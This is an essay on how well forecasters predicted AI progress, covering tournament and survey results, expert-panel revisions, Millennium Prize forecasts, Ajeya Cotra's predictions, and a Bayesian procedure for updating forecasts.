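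That is a modest result for such a famous surprise. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now place about 79 percent of their trust in the experts. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much, because of their record in earlier tournaments, should now trust the two groups about equally. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's 2.3 percent predictions come true about once in 43 times, and the tournament asked 172 questions.

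By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants did. Both groups underestimated AI on all four of these measures:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
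| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows make the forecasts look worse than they were. If each figure is the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, even a calibrated forecaster would average only 50 percent, because half of all results should fall above the median forecast. The results were therefore mildly surprising given the experts' figures of 21, 25 and 44 percent, and more surprising given the superforecasters' figures. All of these results also share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they should count as far fewer than four independent mistakes.

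Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism among specialists about their own fields.

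Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two trivial algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

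The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on MATH. The result still sets a fair standard, although it doesn't show that trends always continue. Someone who claims insight into scaling should be able to forecast better than a straight line drawn through the existing data, and a good average score doesn't prove that they can.

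The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Participants had similar accuracy and only a few of the questions were about AI, so a modest connection could easily have gone undetected. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that general AI exists. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance.

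### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey asked about a single year, so its results came sooner. It drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and unusually confident of rapid progress. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected them by 2040. These were their median forecasts:

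| Question for the end of 2025 | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software fixes | 55% (72% weeks later) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% (24% weeks later) | 40% | 40.7% |
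| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk rating to high | medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy risk rating to medium | low | 65% likely | Yes |
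| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating to high | medium | 40% likely | Void |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench. Some people who explained their low Cybench forecasts had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because the scores would make them look dangerous. On the three risk ratings that OpenAI raised, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

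Revenue was nearly double the forecast because of two errors of about equal size. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36. The forecast also implied that revenue would grow by 3.4 times, but it grew by 4.75 times from the correct starting point, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.40. Only the second error is a mistake about AI, so a forecaster who blamed the whole miss on growth would overcorrect the next year.

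Some people also gave 80 percent intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On average, 81 percent of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent did on revenue. Everyone was predicting the same few outcomes, so one unusual year could raise or lower all of these figures together.

### What benchmarks can test

People who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same on the five benchmarks as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time. Because 90 percent of respondents expected the machines by 2040 and hardly any real sceptics took part, the result doesn't show that believers in scaling and sceptics score equally well.

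Benchmark forecasts would be a weak test of predictions about when general AI will arrive, even with a better mix of forecasters, although people who expected it soon did tend to predict higher scores. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median date was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress toward general AI, which no FrontierMath score can settle.

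Measures of useful work bear more directly on the dispute, though they have their own problems. The revenue result counts against the common view that AI gets more impressive much faster than it gets more useful, since even these enthusiasts underestimated what customers would pay. Other data support that view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmark trends imply. At 80 percent success, the implied horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark figures are partly reconstructed from general capability scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap of that size would remain even after a large correction. Anyone testing scaling should therefore forecast at least one measure of real work alongside the benchmarks.

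### How far the expert panel moved

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks how the same people revise their forecasts. Its members predicted in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

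The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the groups. Since they had expected less from AI, the same fast progress should have surprised them more. Individual changes were much less consistent. Over nine months of rapid progress, 15 percent of panelists raised their estimate by more than one level, but 11 percent lowered it by more than one level. Some may have had good reasons, but many probably just answered a vague question differently the second time.

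The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to check. When the 2026 survey began on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had already happened.

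By the experts' own figures, this called for a large revision. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies one doubling every seven months. A panelist who kept that pace but started from the new measurement would forecast about 6.6 hours for December and eight hours early in 2027. Yet the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, which implies that after 2026 the next doubling would take more than three years. The superforecasters said 2028. A panelist could have good reasons to expect a slowdown like this, such as a shortage of compute, and medians from two questions needn't describe any one person. But anyone who gave both answers should be able to explain what would slow the trend so sharply.

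Later news makes the 2030 date look worse. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If that means a horizon of 40 hours at 50 percent success, and the horizon at 80 percent is a fifth as long, the 80 percent horizon was already about eight hours.

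### A Millennium Prize by 2030

In August and September 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50 percent and another quarter said at most 10 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to such disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

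A year later, AI had apparently solved two Millennium Prize problems, but the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company announced on 8 September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists the Clay Institute's conditions: a solution must appear in a suitable publication, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem to have completed it before. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is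 historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute won't accept a computer's check of the Riemann proof by itself, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

The question about 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, had read the rules and gave only 2 percent for that date, partly with his Brier score in mind. He gave 40 percent for 2030. He will probably get a nearly perfect score of 0.0004 for the 2 percent forecast because he read the rules carefully, so the score won't measure how well he understands AI.

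Panelists who now revise their 20 percent for 2030 should consider how they arrived at it. One might have given AI a 40 percent chance of solving a problem in time, and the Clay Institute a 50 percent chance of approving the solution by 2030. Now that AI has solved a problem, that panelist should move to about 50 percent. Another might have given AI a 22 percent chance and the institute 90 percent, and should move to about 90. Their revised forecasts should differ by 40 points, even though they started with the same forecast and saw the same news.

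The panelists' reasons show the same mixture. Some who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, while others said that current AI can't come up with the new concepts these problems require. If the Clay Institute is slow and the question resolves as "no", both groups will score well, even though the second group's reason has fared badly. Panelists who gave high probabilities often relied on Demis Hassabis's January 2025 statement that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away, but it took twenty months and came from a rival laboratory.

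Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has similar detailed conditions, including publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey. In January 2026, she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, about 3.8 times the figure she was given, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

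Her revised revenue forecast did not reflect her changed view of growth. She predicted $110 billion for the end of 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for the year before. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. Her new prediction implies slightly less growth than the forecast that failed.

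Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of 2026 and five that she gave about 20 percent. In August she judged them early, with help from two AI models, and published the results on Planned Obsolescence:

| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
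| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

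She estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Her calibration will still look perfect if she ends the year with four successes in the first group and one in the second, because counting successes at a deadline doesn't show how early they came. A forecaster should therefore record the dates as well.

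In January Cotra had also given a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Easier milestones then came early, but in August she wrote that she didn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for such extreme events in response, partly because people she respects had told her the original figures were probably too high.

Her caution makes more sense given how much of the year had passed. Suppose the 10 percent had been spread evenly over the year. By mid-August, with no automation so far, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have lowered it to about 4 percent for the remaining four and a half months. If progress is 40 percent faster than expected, those months bring as much progress as just over six months at the old pace, which raises the forecast to about 5 percent. Leaving it at 10 percent would have been a considerable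 increase. An even spread is too simple, since automation was always more likely late in the year than early, but any other assumption would still require some reduction for the months that had passed.

Cotra forecast that the time horizon at 50 percent success would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. She gave a 20 percent chance that it would be less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be more than about 40. By early March she thought the forecast was too low. She had also foreseen a problem with measurement, and METR later warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week on METR's newer tasks, which is close to Cotra's upper figure. A result that high should make Cotra expect faster growth in the horizon, but it doesn't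 discredit her method, because she gave roughly a 20 percent chance to a result at least that high.

### Later, then earlier

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. News reports described the first change as a dramatic retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually. They also changed the default settings of their public model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. Readers who compare one person's old date with another's new one can mistake a difference between the two people for a change in forecast.

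The second move came a few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It concerned the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A commenter on the update's forum copy noted that the new dates fell between the two forecasters' original dates and those of late 2025.

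Kokotajlo changed two main inputs. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, because METR had improved its measurements and new models had kept to the faster trend. He also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple sum shows whether his move fits these changes. Let the horizon start at 1.5 hours in April 2026, and let a year of work be 2,000 hours:

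- Reaching three years of work takes about 12 doublings. At 5.5 months each, that is 66 months.
- At 4 months each, the same 12 doublings take 48 months.
- Reaching one year of work takes about 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the faster pace.

The two changes bring the date forward by about 24 months, 18 from the faster trend and 6 from the lower requirement. Kokotajlo moved his median by about a year and a half, which is, if anything, slightly less than the new inputs imply. This calculation gives later dates than his because his model lets the doublings speed up. A critic should question the lower requirement first, because it rests on one forecaster's impression of one model, whose results also went into the trend, while the faster trend rests on measurements of many models.

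The reversal is consistent with good reasoning, because forecasts that follow Bayes's rule should sometimes reverse direction. A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, because it suggests the forecasters could have anticipated the later revisions and made them immediately.

Forecasters can also be tested for revising too much. If a probability starts at p and ends at 0 or 1 once the answer is known, a Bayesian should expect the squares of all the changes to add up to p(1 − p). For a 20 percent forecast, that is 0.16. Someone who goes from 20 percent to 40 and back twice has made four changes of 0.2, whose squares already add up to 0.16, even though the forecast is back where it started. One forecast can exceed its expected total by bad luck, but a person whose forecasts mostly exceed theirs is reacting to noise.

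New evidence can make a forecaster less certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected another year of data to narrow its range of dates, but that the range could widen if progress turned out slower, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years.

### Revising after a hit or a miss

The errors in these records suggest a procedure:

1. **Judge the result by the written rules, then note separately what happened in substance.** AI may fail to win a Millennium Prize by 2027, but it solved the problems.
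2. **Look up the probability you gave it and estimate what a rival view would have given.** The ratio between them limits how far the result should move you. A hit that everyone expected calls for almost no change.
3. **Find the input that was wrong.** It may be an old starting figure, a growth rate, the level of ability that a task requires or the speed of an institution. Daniel Litt did this when he conceded his bet and named the assumptions that had failed.
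4. **Change that input everywhere you used it.** Someone who accepts a shorter doubling time for this year's forecast should use it for 2030 too, or explain why the trend will slow.
5. **Subtract for time that has passed without the event.**
6. **Do the arithmetic again, and write down the old number, the new one and the reason.** This would have caught the difference between a fivefold increase and $110 billion.

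The second step usually changes a forecast of general AI less than people expect. For example, a forecaster might think AI progress over the next decade is equally likely to be fast or slow. They give general AI by 2035 a 50 percent chance if progress is fast and a 10 percent chance if it is slow, which averages to 30 percent. They also give a benchmark score a 70 percent chance of passing some level this year if progress is fast and a 30 percent chance if it is slow.

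If the score passes, the chance that progress is fast rises from 50 to 70 percent, and the forecast for general AI rises from 30 to 38 percent. If it doesn't pass, the forecast falls to 22 percent. A passing score could not justify raising the forecast to 60 percent, because even certainty that progress is fast would raise it only to 50. To go higher, the forecaster would need evidence that fast progress leads to general AI more often than they had thought, and another benchmark score is unlikely to provide it.

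New data can also mislead forecasters who use it to revise. FrontierMath's best score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent when OpenAI announced its o3 model, while people were answering AI Digest's survey. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it, so the forecasts improved overall but overshot slightly. Part of the jump came from a difference in testing, because the 24 percent was OpenAI's own measurement and Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 was 18.7 percent. A forecaster who had waited for Epoch AI's measurement, or revised only partway until then, would have avoided some of the overshoot.
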